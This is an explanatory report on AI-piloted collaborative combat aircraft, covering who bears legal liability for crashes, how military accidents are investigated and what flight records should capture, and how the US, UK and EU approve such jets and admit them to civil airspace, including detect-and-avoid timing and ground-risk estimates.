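Both American CCA makers supply an airframe and its autopilot, but a different company may supply the mission software. Brigadier General Helfrich said in September 2026 that the Air Force was close to choosing that supplier, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones in the coming months*. Because the Air Force will decide which company's software flies on which aircraft, it may share the blame if the software and aircraft work badly together.

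The mission software in the collision case might have detected the light aircraft but planned a tighter turn than the autopilot allowed, as in the earlier example of the 6 g turn. The mission software's maker could then say that it never received the lower limit, and the autopilot's maker could say that the autopilot enforced the limit correctly.

The outcome would then depend on the Air Force's common standard. If the standard required the autopilot to report a new limit within a tenth of a second and the autopilot took a full second, its maker broke the specification. If the standard gave no deadline, either company could be liable for not doing better, judging by the air-conditioner example. But if Air Force engineers had considered a deadline and rejected it, the contractor defence might protect both companies, and the exception for policy judgments would protect the government. In that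 case, plaintiffs could prove that a bad design caused the deaths and still lose every suit, leaving them to rely on the Military Claims Act or on Congress.

State law also affects how much victims recover. Suppose the damages are $10 million, and a jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the mission software's maker, 20 percent to the autopilot's maker and 30 percent to the Air Force, which is immune. The victims receive $7 million in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, and $10 million in a state where either company can be made to pay for the whole loss.

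Victims also have to prove which company's work failed. Boyle's father made a second claim, that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the helicopter's automatic flight control system. He lost that claim because he could not show that Sikorsky's work, rather than the Navy's, was to blame. The CCA has three layers of software and frequent updates, so its victims would have little chance of tracing a failure to one company without the flight records.

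### Three kinds of responsibility in war

Foreign civilians harmed in a war can rarely use the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act, as published by GovInfo, excludes claims arising from "combatant activities" in time of war and any claim that arises in a foreign country. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1998), combatant activities include those necessary to and directly connected with the fighting, and the exclusion can apply even if Congress has not declared war. A collaborative combat aircraft's flight to a combat patrol would probably qualify, even if the aircraft had not yet met an enemy.

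Makers have had less certain protection from lawsuits since *Hencely*. Before that decision, several appeals courts had blocked almost any suit over contractors' work in combat under military command. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) explains that contractors now need to show that their conduct could count as the government's own. The dissenting justices objected that such trials would expose sensitive documents and put military decisions before juries. Their concern applies strongly to a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), whose sensor data and tactics are secret. Congress could restore the broader protection by law.

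International law treats state responsibility, the criminal guilt of commanders and payment to victims as separate matters. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay the families $61.8 million. Nobody faced criminal charges. American courts rejected a suit against the government and the companies that helped build the ship's air defence system.

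A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or software chose the target. The other state or the victims still have to show that the attack broke the law, and an attack based on a reasonable mistake may not have broken it. In the drilling-lorry case from the previous section, the order with a 45 percent chance of hitting a civilian lorry would probably breach the duty to take feasible precautions, but the order with a 2 percent chance might not.

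Convicting the commander would be harder. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander committed one. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, but it usually requires intent, and the commander who gave the broad order intended to hit missile launchers. Dereliction of duty, tried by court-martial, would be a more realistic charge.

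Victims may get money without any finding of guilt, but they have no right to it. The Army's claims rules, published in the eCFR, lift the foreign-country exclusion for some types of claim but keep the combat exclusion. Congress has separately allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilians harmed by US operations, but the Pentagon made no such payments in 2020.

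### The drone that crashed in Zagreb

None of these routes works if nobody can establish whose aircraft it was. On the night of 10 March 2022, a Tu-141 crashed near student dormitories in Zagreb, Croatia. The Tu-141 is a Soviet-made reconnaissance jet, about 14 metres long, that follows a route programmed before launch. The aircraft that crashed came from the direction of Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary, and flew over Croatia for about seven minutes. It damaged some 40 parked cars but injured nobody.

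Croatia had the wreckage and a radar track, and its defence minister said investigators had found traces of explosives. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching the drone. Ukraine was the likelier operator because it was known to have returned its Tu-141s to service after 2014. But the drone's model alone was not enough to establish who had launched it or whether it had strayed by accident. Whoever launched it owed Croatia an explanation and probably compensation, but neither government publicly accepted responsibility.

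An American CCA would be easier to identify today because only the United States flies the two types, but that will change if allies buy them. A government could also admit that an aircraft was its own but claim that an enemy had sent it off course with false GPS signals. A flight recorder could settle both disputes if foreign investigators could read it, but militaries have good reasons to encrypt their recorders.

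### How the military investigates its own accidents

The US Air Force usually investigates a serious accident twice. First, a safety board tries to find the cause quickly to prevent another accident. It can promise confidentiality to witnesses and manufacturers' engineers, and the Air Force may not use what they say to discipline anyone or defend a lawsuit. An accident investigation board then prepares a public report using evidence that is not confidential.

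The promise of confidentiality is valuable in investigating AI-piloted aircraft because an engineer is more likely to admit, for example, that the training data contained no slow aircraft if the admission cannot be used in court. But the most useful explanation may then stay secret. The public board can investigate the same problem, though it may not know what to look for without the engineer's statement.

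Even the public report has limited use in court. Under federal law, claimants in a civil suit can use the facts the board collected as evidence, but not its opinion about the cause. The government can also refuse to release an accident report to protect military secrets. It won that right in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians who died when a B-29 crashed while testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. Judges who face the same claim about a CCA should read the records privately before accepting it.

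Civil investigators have a smaller role. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to civil aircraft and ordinarily leaves purely military crashes to the armed forces. It investigated the Moncks Corner collision because the Cessna was civil, and reported its findings in *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The NTSB would investigate the imagined CCA collision for the same reason. If the CCA had crashed alone and injured people on the ground, the military would probably have investigated its own accident.

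### Who reviewed the YFQ-42A crash

General Atomics and the Air Force jointly investigated the YFQ-42A crash of April 2026, according to Defense One, so the company whose autopilot had failed helped determine the cause. The investigation needed the company's engineers, who understood the new autopilot best, but an outside reviewer could have tested their explanation. General Atomics did not name the "technical authorities" that endorsed the corrected software. The public accounts do not mention any NTSB involvement.

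As of early December 2026, eight months after the crash, no full report appears to be public, and neither the Air Force nor the company appears to have announced an accident investigation board. The delay alone is not suspicious, because other accident reports have taken as long. *Pilot's Accidental Fuel Shutoff Caused OA-1K Skyraider II Crash* (D'Urso, 2026) covers a board report that came out eight months after the accident, and *KC-46A boom mishap caused by operator and F-22 pilot errors, investigation finds* (Military Times, 2026) covers a report that took eleven months. But the Air Force ordered the FQ-42A into production ten weeks after the crash, so it relied on evidence that outsiders still cannot check.

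### What an AI-piloted aircraft should record

After a crewed aircraft crashes, investigators can ask the crew what they saw and intended. The OA-1K board found that a trainee pilot had accidentally shut off the fuel, and named task saturation and poor communication as contributing factors. After a CCA crash, investigators can interview the supervisor, but only the aircraft's records can show what the software detected and why the aircraft turned.

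| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Version of each software layer, and the latest update | Whether other aircraft have the same fault |
| Weight, fuel, weapons and limits loaded before take-off | Whether the software started with wrong figures |
| Raw sensor data, and the software's interpretation of them | Whether a sensor missed the light aircraft or the software misidentified it |
| The supervisor's orders, and the picture on the screen | Whether the supervisor could have noticed and acted |
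| Commands passed between mission and flight autonomy | Which layer made the mistake |
| Each override by the safety monitor | Whether the monitor acted too late or made things worse |
| State of the radio link and navigation signals | Whether jamming or false signals played a part |
| Training data, test results and known faults | What the makers and the Air Force knew beforehand |

An investigator would need a record of both the supervisor's orders and the manoeuvres the software selected, because the orders alone would leave out most of the flight.

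The records also need a common clock. If the CCA and the light aircraft approach each other at 250 metres per second, a timing error of half a second puts the distance between them off by 125 metres. It could make an alert appear to come before a turn when it came after. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since sensor data at 100 megabits per second would fill only 180 gigabytes in a four-hour flight.

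Engineers with complete records can replay the flight and change one input, such as the aircraft's weight, to find out whether that input caused the mistake. A human crew cannot repeat a flight this exactly. The replay works only if the recorder also saves timing and any random numbers the software used.

Investigators may need some evidence from before the flight. Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026) describes an engine failure that investigators linked to damage in 2021, when the engine was in a different aircraft. Technicians had not inspected the part that later failed. Software can also carry an old fault into a new aircraft, so the Air Force should keep each version's training and repair history for as long as any aircraft uses software derived from it.

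### Britain's duty holders

Before a military flight, Britain names the people who would be responsible for an accident, whereas investigators usually try to establish this afterwards. Its system grew out of the loss of a Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the work meant to prove the aircraft safe had suffered from a widespread assumption that it was "safe anyway". The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying.

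Each military aircraft now comes under a chain of duty holders, usually a station commander, a more senior operational commander and the head of the service. They are personally accountable for risk to life, including that of people on the ground. They must show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. A duty holder who cannot show this must stop the flying or pass the decision up the chain.

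The British duty holder system suits AI-piloted aircraft better than blaming whichever supervisor was on shift. A duty holder such as a station commander can ground the fleet or demand another test, while a supervisor with a blank screen can do neither. The system is also more useful than having a general accept blame for whatever happens, because a duty holder has to reduce the risk as well as accept it. The US military also requires officials to accept known risks, with more senior officials accepting greater ones, but a British duty holder remains accountable for as long as the aircraft fly.

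Duty holders may find it hard to know how large the risk is. They can judge a worn engine part from thousands of similar parts, but may have only a few dozen flights on a new autopilot and none on mission software installed the night before. If updates arrive every day, the duty holder's signature could become the kind of routine that Haddon-Cave criticised. A station commander may also be accountable for shared code that a different organisation chose and that several bases use.

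Britain could deal with both by naming a duty holder for the mission software across the whole fleet. That person could approve small updates in advance if the safety monitor and its limits stayed the same and the new version passed a fixed set of tests. Any update that changed those limits, or let the aircraft continue for longer without a link, would need a new decision. The system would still cover only flight safety. The commander who ordered an attack would remain responsible for whether it was lawful, and an injured civilian would still need a separate route to compensation.

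## Who may let a military aircraft fly among civil traffic

A duty holder can approve or stop a flight but does not control the airspace around it. A military authority judges whether most military aircraft are fit to fly, and a civil regulator decides which civil airspace they may enter. This division rests on the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention.

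### What the Chicago Convention requires

The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft (Article 3). Aircraft in military, customs or police service are state aircraft, and each government regulates its own but has two main obligations. Its state aircraft need permission to fly over or land in another country, and it must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when it writes rules for them.

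The convention does not define due regard or give a minimum distance, so each military sets its own standard. US military crews in international airspace may leave the civil procedures if, for example, the weather is clear enough to see other traffic or a radar keeps them clear of it. The first option depends on a pilot being able to see other aircraft, so a CCA would have to rely on radar or another sensor that does the same job.

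Under Article 8, aircraft flown without a pilot need special permission to cross another country, and governments must control their flights in regions open to civil aircraft so as to "obviate danger to civil aircraft". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that administers the convention, counts both remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft as pilotless, so Article 8 makes no distinction between an MQ-9 and a CCA.

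Article 8, read together with Article 3, binds only civil drones. A military jet needs permission to cross a border under either article, but the safety duties differ. Article 3 requires a government to take care ("due regard"), while under Article 8 it must actually prevent the danger ("obviate danger"). A government that voluntarily applied Article 8 to its CCA would accept the stricter duty.

The exemption can leave civil drones more restricted than military ones at sea. Beyond 12 nautical miles from the coast, no country owns the airspace, and civil aircraft must follow the convention's rules. According to a 2026 article published by Mondaq, these rules assume certificates of airworthiness, licensed pilots and two-way voice radio, which many civil drones cannot provide. The FAA can waive its own rules for these drones but not US treaty obligations. A drone carrying medicine between two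 American islands may therefore face a legal obstacle that a missile-carrying CCA on the same route does not.

### The United States

The American armed forces approve their own aircraft. In the Air Force, engineers compare a design with military airworthiness criteria, and an official signs the approval. The FAA does not repeat this work, because federal law treats military aircraft as public aircraft, which need no civil airworthiness certificate.

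The FAA controls the airspace. The military can fly a CCA inside a restricted area reserved for its use, but elsewhere it normally needs a certificate of waiver or authorization from the FAA. FAA rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, and an uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to do this, so the certificate specifies a substitute, such as a chase aircraft or ground radar. It also specifies where and at what altitudes the aircraft may fly, and what it must do if it loses its link.

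Years ago, when the Air Force still flew the MQ-1, its airspace chief, Steven Pennington, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it planned to move beyond this procedure to "routine access", first using ground sensors to detect other traffic and later using sensors on the aircraft. The certificate still appears to be the standard procedure in 2026. Public accounts of this year's CCA flights leave out the FAA's conditions and whether any of the jets left restricted airspace.

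Federal law lets military commanders depart from the FAA's air traffic rules in a military emergency or urgent military necessity, provided they notify the FAA as early as they can. This exception might cover a CCA sent to intercept an intruder, but it would be a poor basis for regular training flights.

Ownership also affects who regulates the aircraft. A jet that a company still owns and flies for its own purposes is civil and needs an experimental certificate from the FAA. The regulator can therefore change when the Air Force takes delivery.

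A CCA cannot fly under the rules for commercial drones. Part 107 covers civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms), and normally keeps them below 400 feet and 100 miles per hour. Part 108, which the FAA proposed in 2025 for longer flights, would admit heavier drones but also keep them below 400 feet. The safety case for such rules does not extend to a jet, which has far more kinetic energy. A 25-kilogram drone at 100 miles per hour has about 25 kilojoules, while a 4,000-kilogram jet at 200 metres per second has 80 megajoules, about 3,200 times as much.

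### The United Kingdom

In Britain the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates both the aircraft and how the military flies it. The MAA belongs to the Ministry of Defence but is separate from the squadrons that fly and the teams that buy aircraft. Its procedure for a large uncrewed aircraft has four main stages:

1. The operator puts the aircraft on the military register.
2. The official responsible for the type's airworthiness explains to the MAA what the aircraft is, where it will fly and what risk it poses. An MAA panel assigns a category and issues a letter, without which the aircraft may not make its first flight.
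3. For test flights, the aircraft needs a Military Permit to Fly (Development), under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5880 Issue 9*.
4. For regular service, it needs a Release to Service, and in the highest category a Military Type Certificate, which confirms that the design is airworthy.

The categories come from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA)'s *RA 1600*, which the regulator rewrote in November 2025. The four lowest are for drones under 25 kilograms, so a combat jet must be in one of the top two, Specific S2 or Certified. In February 2026 the MAA began changing the paperwork for small drones but did not change the process for these two categories, according to its *MAA RI 2026 09* (2026).

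An S2 aircraft that flies beyond its remote pilot's sight in British-managed airspace must stay in segregated airspace, which is closed to other traffic. The same rule applies to a Certified aircraft unless it can detect and avoid other aircraft while its control link is lost. A system that shows traffic to someone on the ground and waits for a decision would not meet this condition. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA2320 Issue 5* also allows case-by-case approval of flights outside segregated airspace if there is an operational imperative.

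RA 1600 permits autonomous operations in every category, with procedures for anything the remote pilot is not directly controlling. It defines autonomous operations as flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, and excludes emergency procedures from that definition. A CCA that takes orders from a supervisor over a working link is therefore not operating autonomously by the MAA's definition, even if its maker calls it autonomous. If it loses the link and flies home, it is following an emergency procedure. If it continues its task as its operators planned, the flight looks much more like an autonomous operation, and the MAA would need evidence about the mission software as well as the route home.

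The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) decides how the country's airspace is divided. Its policy on special use airspace covers areas where access must be limited, either to protect a particular operation or to protect others from it (Civil Aviation Authority). To close a new area to other traffic, the military must go through the CAA's airspace change process. The CAA leaves regulation of the aircraft to the MAA. When planning its own drone test sites, the CAA excluded military-only technology because it regulates technology meant for civil use, according to a Civil Aviation Authority summary.

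### The European Union

The EU has no single authority that could approve a combat jet. Its main aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139, excludes aircraft on military service, though member states must ensure that such aircraft fly with due regard for civil safety. EASA's certificates and the EU's civil drone rules therefore do not apply to a CCA on a military flight. Each country's military authority assesses the aircraft, and each country decides where in its airspace the aircraft may fly, within common European rules for managing airspace.

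Member states have written shared military airworthiness requirements through the European Defence Agency, but these bind a country only if it adopts them. A German certificate would give Polish or French officials useful evidence, but they could still ask for more evidence or refuse entry under Article 3. This is a bigger problem in Europe than in the United States because a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 900 kilometres in an hour and could cross several countries in that time.

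Airbus and the American company Kratos have already flown the U740 Valkyrie, a CCA, in Europe, and hope to deliver it to Germany and others by 2029. Airforce Technology's *Airbus and Kratos complete first European flight of U740 Valkyrie* gives the location only as a facility in Northern Europe, so it is unclear which country approved the flight. The flight does not show that Germany would accept the aircraft.

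| | Who approves the aircraft | Who decides on civil airspace |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The armed service that flies it | FAA |
| United Kingdom | MAA | CAA, while the MAA sets its own limits on uncrewed flights |
| European Union | Each member state's military authority | Each member state |

### Is it safe to divide the decision?

There are good reasons for keeping civil regulators out of military airworthiness. Civil regulators have little experience of aircraft that carry missiles or turn at 6 g, and much of the evidence is secret. They can also protect other traffic and the public without understanding the aircraft, even if it is badly designed, by keeping it in a large enough closed area.

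This protection disappears when the aircraft enters shared airspace. If the Air Force asked the FAA to let CCA fly through a busy corridor to a training range, the FAA could set the altitude and hours and require a lost-link plan, but it would normally rely on the Air Force's judgment that the autopilot works. A fault like the one behind the YFQ-42A crash would be in a part of the system that the FAA does not certify.

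The Air Force also has an interest in approving the aircraft, because it wants it in service. Britain's arrangement is better on this point because the MAA does not buy or fly the aircraft, although it still answers to the same ministry. A civil regulator cannot certify the jet, but it could narrow the gap by refusing it access to civil airspace until the military shares its test evidence in confidence.

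### Euro Hawk

In 2007 the German government ordered a prototype of Euro Hawk, a large surveillance drone, before settling how to certify it. The aircraft was a version of the American RQ-4 Global Hawk with German sensors that intercepted radio and radar signals. The government planned to buy four more. Euro Hawk would cruise at about 18 kilometres, well above airliners, so it would meet most civil traffic while climbing and descending.

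The prototype flew from California to Bavaria in July 2011 and tested its sensors in early 2013, under a provisional permit and in airspace cleared of other traffic. In May 2013 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, cancelled the purchase. Germany had spent more than €500 million, part of it on the sensors, which it hoped to put in another aircraft. The ministry expected full certification to cost roughly €500–600 million more, with no guarantee of success.

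Euro Hawk faced two main obstacles. It had no system for automatically avoiding other aircraft, and German inspectors lacked much of the technical documentation they needed to check its design, which the US Air Force had accepted under its own rules. A few dozen test flights could not make up for the missing documentation. The manufacturers, Northrop Grumman and EADS, disputed the ministry's account and called reports of excessive certification costs inaccurate.

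Italy's military authority showed that the design could be certified when it gave a type certificate in 2019 to the version of the Global Hawk that NATO had bought. But Germany had similar trouble again in 2020, when it dropped plans to carry the sensors on another relative of the Global Hawk, the MQ-4C Triton, because the ministry concluded that the aircraft would not meet the safety standards for European airspace in time. Germany chose crewed business jets instead.

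Euro Hawk was remotely piloted and its flight software was conventional. A European country that bought an American CCA would need similar documents, as well as evidence about the aircraft's mission software, which might come from a different company and change every few weeks. The country should therefore secure access to that evidence in the purchase contract.

### Protector

Britain's Protector is a version of the MQ-9B, which General Atomics started developing in 2014 as a successor to the MQ-9A Reaper. The company redesigned the aircraft so that it could be certified to STANAG 4671, a NATO airworthiness standard for large drones. According to Airframer, the aircraft has lightning and fire protection, anti-icing systems and a structure that tolerates fatigue. The engineers also built the flight-critical software to civil aviation standards, but those standards would not be enough for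 a controller trained by machine learning.

British regulators had been cautious about large drones. In 2015 a Watchkeeper flew for an hour under air traffic control in Welsh controlled airspace, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) called the flight "a one-off", according to FlightGlobal. Protector was designed to be certified, but it still had to start in segregated airspace. It first flew in Britain in November 2023, under a military permit. The RAF still needed test flights to gather evidence for a safety argument that Protector could mix with other traffic. Those flights depended on new segregated airspace and a diversion airfield, and the RAF requested an airspace trial so that Protector could reach that airfield, according to a CAA page.

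The Ministry of Defence told Janes (2023) that it expected a Military Type Certificate and flights in civil controlled airspace in 2024, but the MAA did not issue the certificate until 29 April 2025, about eleven years after development began. A CCA developed as quickly as the YFQ-44A could be in production long before anyone had assembled this kind of evidence.

Britain ordered 16 Protectors under contracts worth £65 million for the first three and £195 million for the rest. No public figure appears to exist for the cost of certification alone, so that cost can't be compared directly with Germany's estimate.

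Protector's certificate mainly concerns whether the aircraft is likely to fail and fall on someone. The MAA has a separate rule on detect and avoid, because an airworthy drone can still hit a glider it has not detected. Reports of the certificate made it sound like a general permission. General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025) announced that the aircraft was safe to fly without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas. The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) reported that it no longer had to stay in specially restricted airspace. The public accounts do not explain how Protector satisfies the detect-and-avoid rule, or whether it depends on controllers to keep other aircraft away.

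Cole (2025) objected in *RAF's new armed drone given approval to fly freely over UK* that large military drones continue to crash for many reasons. The MQ-9A's record supports his concern, but the MQ-9B is a substantially different design and needs its own record, which it has begun to build in operational use. According to UKNIP, a Protector monitored Russian ships in the English Channel in October 2026, though a patrol over water provides little evidence about flying among light aircraft inland.

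### Britain's pilotless combat aircraft

Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, the head of the RAF, wrote in November 2026 that "Uncrewed fighter jets will start flying in UK airspace next year" (LBC's *RAF chief admits next generation of manned planes could be UK's last*). The leading candidate is Brontanax, a jet about the size of a Hawk trainer that BAE Systems unveiled in July. A Typhoon pilot or a commander on the ground could direct it. BAE has not disclosed how much the jet can do without human control (The War Zone's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK's Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, 2026).

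BAE plans ground trials in the first half of 2027 and flights from an RAF site in the second half, according to Aerospace Testing International. Dave Holmes, who runs the BAE division that built the jet, said that flying an autonomous aircraft of this size in Britain would be a national first and that regulators were "also on the journey with us". BAE's previous stealthy combat drone, Taranis, first flew in 2013 at Australia's Woomera range, a huge, nearly empty area that few places in Britain can match.

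The MAA will almost certainly have to approve the Brontanax flights, although no public announcement appears to name the approving body. The aircraft can still count as military even though BAE paid for it, because RA 1600 covers company-owned aircraft on the military register, and British law lets a minister certify that an aircraft is to count as military. Breaking Defense reported that the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, has said the government will adopt Brontanax as its "operational concept demonstrator", which makes military approval even more likely.

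On that route, BAE would need a categorisation letter from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) and a development permit before the first flight. The MAA's *RA2370 Issue 6*, which governs test flying, also covers prototypes and new kinds of flying whose risks are poorly understood. The MAA expects to decide on a category within 60 working days, so a flight on 1 July 2027 would require a complete application by about early April, though the MAA encourages operators to apply much sooner. It has also asked for suggestions to improve its permit rules, according to its *MAA regulatory notices (RN)*, so the requirements could change before Brontanax flies.

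The first flights will probably take place in segregated airspace, because a new aircraft is unlikely to have an approved way of avoiding other aircraft if it loses its link. The MAA's exception for operational imperatives would also be hard to apply to a test. "UK airspace" in Smyth's article therefore does not necessarily mean airspace that airliners are using at the time.

The choice of RAF site could decide whether BAE keeps to its timetable. An existing danger area, which warns other aircraft of hazardous activity or keeps them away from it, might be usable with little change. Setting up a new permanent area could take years. The proposal for Protector's segregated airspace entered the CAA's process in 2019, and the aircraft first flew in Britain in 2023. A temporary closure would be faster, but the CAA would still have to weigh its effect on other traffic.

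Flights over the sea would put fewer people at risk, but the rules there have needed correction. In February 2026 the Military Aviation Authority said in *Operating Uncrewed Air Systems Outside of UK Territorial Airspace* that its wording on uncrewed flights beyond British territorial waters misrepresented its intent. Brontanax could reportedly join a NATO exercise as early as 2027. If the exercise is abroad, the host country and any country on the way would have to give permission under Article 3.

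BAE's senior military adviser, Sir Gerry Mayhew, calls Brontanax "an operational platform" and not a prototype, but a development permit would cover only test flying. Regular service would need a separate approval, and its date is unsettled. BAE is aiming for service before 2030, while *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) describes a demonstrator that will inform an operational aircraft for the early 2030s. Neither BAE nor the ministry has said whether that later aircraft will be designed, as Protector was, to fly outside segregated airspace.

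## What a regulator must weigh before giving access to civil airspace

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that leaves closed airspace can hit another aircraft or fall on people below. A lost radio link, a misheard instruction or a hijacker makes either accident more likely, and live weapons make it deadlier. Regulators already manage most of these risks for remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9, so they mainly have to work out what changes, including what improves, when software chooses the manoeuvres.

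### Keeping clear of other aircraft

The pilot of a crewed aircraft has to watch for other traffic and stay "well clear" of it. American rules leave the distance to the pilot's judgment, but software needs a specific distance. The sensors and software that replace the pilot's eyes are called "detect and avoid". A standards text in the GlobalSpec catalogue describes their two functions. The first is to keep the aircraft well clear, with enough warning for a remote pilot to coordinate a change of course with air traffic control. The second is collision avoidance, which is a last resort.

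The American numbers come from RTCA, whose aviation standards the FAA often adopts. Its current standard for large drones is DO-365C, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), amended in March 2025. The values below come from the previous edition, as reported in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022). The current edition appears to keep them.

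| Situation | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, other aircraft reports its position | 0.66 nautical miles (about 4,000 feet) | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
| Other aircraft reports nothing | 2,200 feet | 450 feet | None |
| Near an airport | 1,500 feet | 450 feet | None |

Two aircraft stop being well clear only if they break all the limits in the same row at once, so they may cross at the same point on the map if one is 1,000 feet higher. The time limit is the time left until their closest approach. If two jets meet head-on at 450 knots each (a knot is one nautical mile, or 1.85 kilometres, per hour), the distance between them shrinks by a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they stop being well clear while still almost nine nautical miles apart.

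These limits assume that positions are known exactly, but measurements always have some error. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a paper on coordinating flight paths, adds an allowance for uncertainty to a similar definition. The radar that Serres and colleagues simulated had a typical error of one degree in direction. At five nautical miles, that is about 530 feet, or about a quarter of the 2,200-foot limit.

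Most aircraft are easy to find because they carry a transponder, which replies to radar signals. Many also broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B. But the FAA (2023) requires ADS-B only in specified airspace, and some gliders, balloons and older light aircraft have neither device. A draft of the FAA's *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025) calls such traffic non-cooperative. The term also covers aircraft whose equipment has failed or whose crews have switched it off. A CCA could be non-cooperative too, because American military aircraft may stop broadcasting on sensitive missions. The Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, was not broadcasting ADS-B.

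A remotely piloted aircraft can detect non-cooperative traffic with its own radar. In June 2018 NASA's Ikhana, a version of the MQ-9, made the first FAA-approved flight of its kind in controlled airspace without an escort aircraft. The US border agency's Guardian, another version, has flown thousands of hours in civil airspace with this kind of system, according to FliegerWeb's *MALE RPAS Flug des MQ-9 Ikhana*. These flights are the best precedent for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), but a jet-powered CCA can fly more than twice as fast as an MQ-9.

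### Are the standards fast enough for a jet?

The FAA's draft sorts radars by the speed of the aircraft carrying them. The fastest class with fixed values covers aircraft flying at up to 291 knots, the highest speed allowed below 10,000 feet. The FAA allows 25 seconds between detection and the start of the avoidance manoeuvre. The final version took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*.

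The table shows how long an aircraft has left to manoeuvre in three head-on encounters, if its radar detects the other aircraft at about five nautical miles.

| Encounter | Time from detection to meeting | Left after a 25-second delay | Left after a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 291 knots, light aircraft at 100 | 47 seconds | 22 seconds | 37 seconds |
| CCA at 450 knots, light aircraft at 100 | 33 seconds | 8 seconds | 23 seconds |
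| CCA at 450 knots, another jet at 450 | 20 seconds | None | 10 seconds |

The 291-knot drone has just enough time. It needs about 21 seconds to move 2,200 feet to one side at 1.5 degrees per second, the turn rate the FAA gives for its class. The CCA and the other jet would pass each other, or collide, five seconds before the CCA began to turn. If the other jet broadcasts its position, the CCA can detect it from much farther away. Serres and colleagues set their ADS-B limit at 20 nautical miles, which would give the two jets 80 seconds.

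People account for most of the 25-second delay. In the same simulations, the remote pilot took an average of 5 seconds to begin responding, 11 to coordinate with air traffic control and 3 to carry out the manoeuvre. The equipment and the radio link added another 5. An AI pilot could respond without waiting for a person or a radio link, which is its clearest safety advantage over an MQ-9.

The FAA's order allows for faster responses. Its B2 radar class normally has a delay of 10 seconds, and manufacturers can set the speed and turn rate to suit the aircraft. A CCA making a 4 g turn at 450 knots would need about 7 seconds to move 2,200 feet, so it would have 3 seconds to spare in the encounter between two jets. One late radar detection could use up that margin.

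The standards therefore allow for a fast jet without showing that one is safe. Serres and colleagues ran at least a million encounters for each scenario, but their fastest drone flew at 291 knots. They also simulated only one other aircraft at a time and left out equipment failures. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) list small drones, high-altitude aircraft, air taxis and cargo flights among the uses its committee is working on, but not combat jets. The next edition of the standards, which RTCA projected for December 2026, adds a class of collision avoidance equipment to support air taxis. A CCA developer would have to repeat the simulations with the jet's own speed, turn rate and sensors.

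High speed does make it easier to know where to look for slower aircraft, because any on a collision course will be almost straight ahead. If a 450-knot CCA and a 100-knot light aircraft are on steady courses towards a collision, the light aircraft will be within 13 degrees of the CCA's nose, where a fighter's radar works best.

Automatic avoidance maneuvers must also be compatible with what the other aircraft does. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) explains that if both aircraft climb, neither avoids the other. The edition of the RTCA standard it examined did not specify which one should climb. Airliners carry equipment that coordinates their maneuvers so that one climbs and the other descends. A CCA needs to take part in this coordination and follow the result, even if its mission software has planned something else. CCA flying in groups must also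 avoid one another, but ASTM (2025), which publishes a separate standard for smaller drones, has left the safety thresholds for collisions between two uncrewed aircraft to future work.

### People on the ground

A regulator can estimate the danger to people below with a short formula:

**expected casualties per flight hour = crash rate × lethal area × population density × share of people without shelter**

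The lethal area is the ground on which a crash would kill or badly injure anyone in the open. For illustration, suppose an aircraft crashes once in 10,000 flight hours, its lethal area is 0.001 square kilometres (about four tennis courts), and everyone on the ground is in the open.

| People per square kilometre | Expected casualties per flight hour | One casualty every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
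| 1 | 0.0000001 | 10 million hours |

If buildings protected half the people, both risks would halve. But a roof that stops a small drone may not stop a jet weighing several tonnes, so regulators should be sceptical of calculations that assume buildings protect many people. The lethal area is also easy to underestimate. A jet that hits the ground at a shallow angle and slides for 300 metres along a path 10 metres wide covers three times the area in the example.

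The method that European regulators use for many civil drones has a target of no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. The rate would be 100 times that target for the flight over the town and a tenth of it for the flight over empty country.

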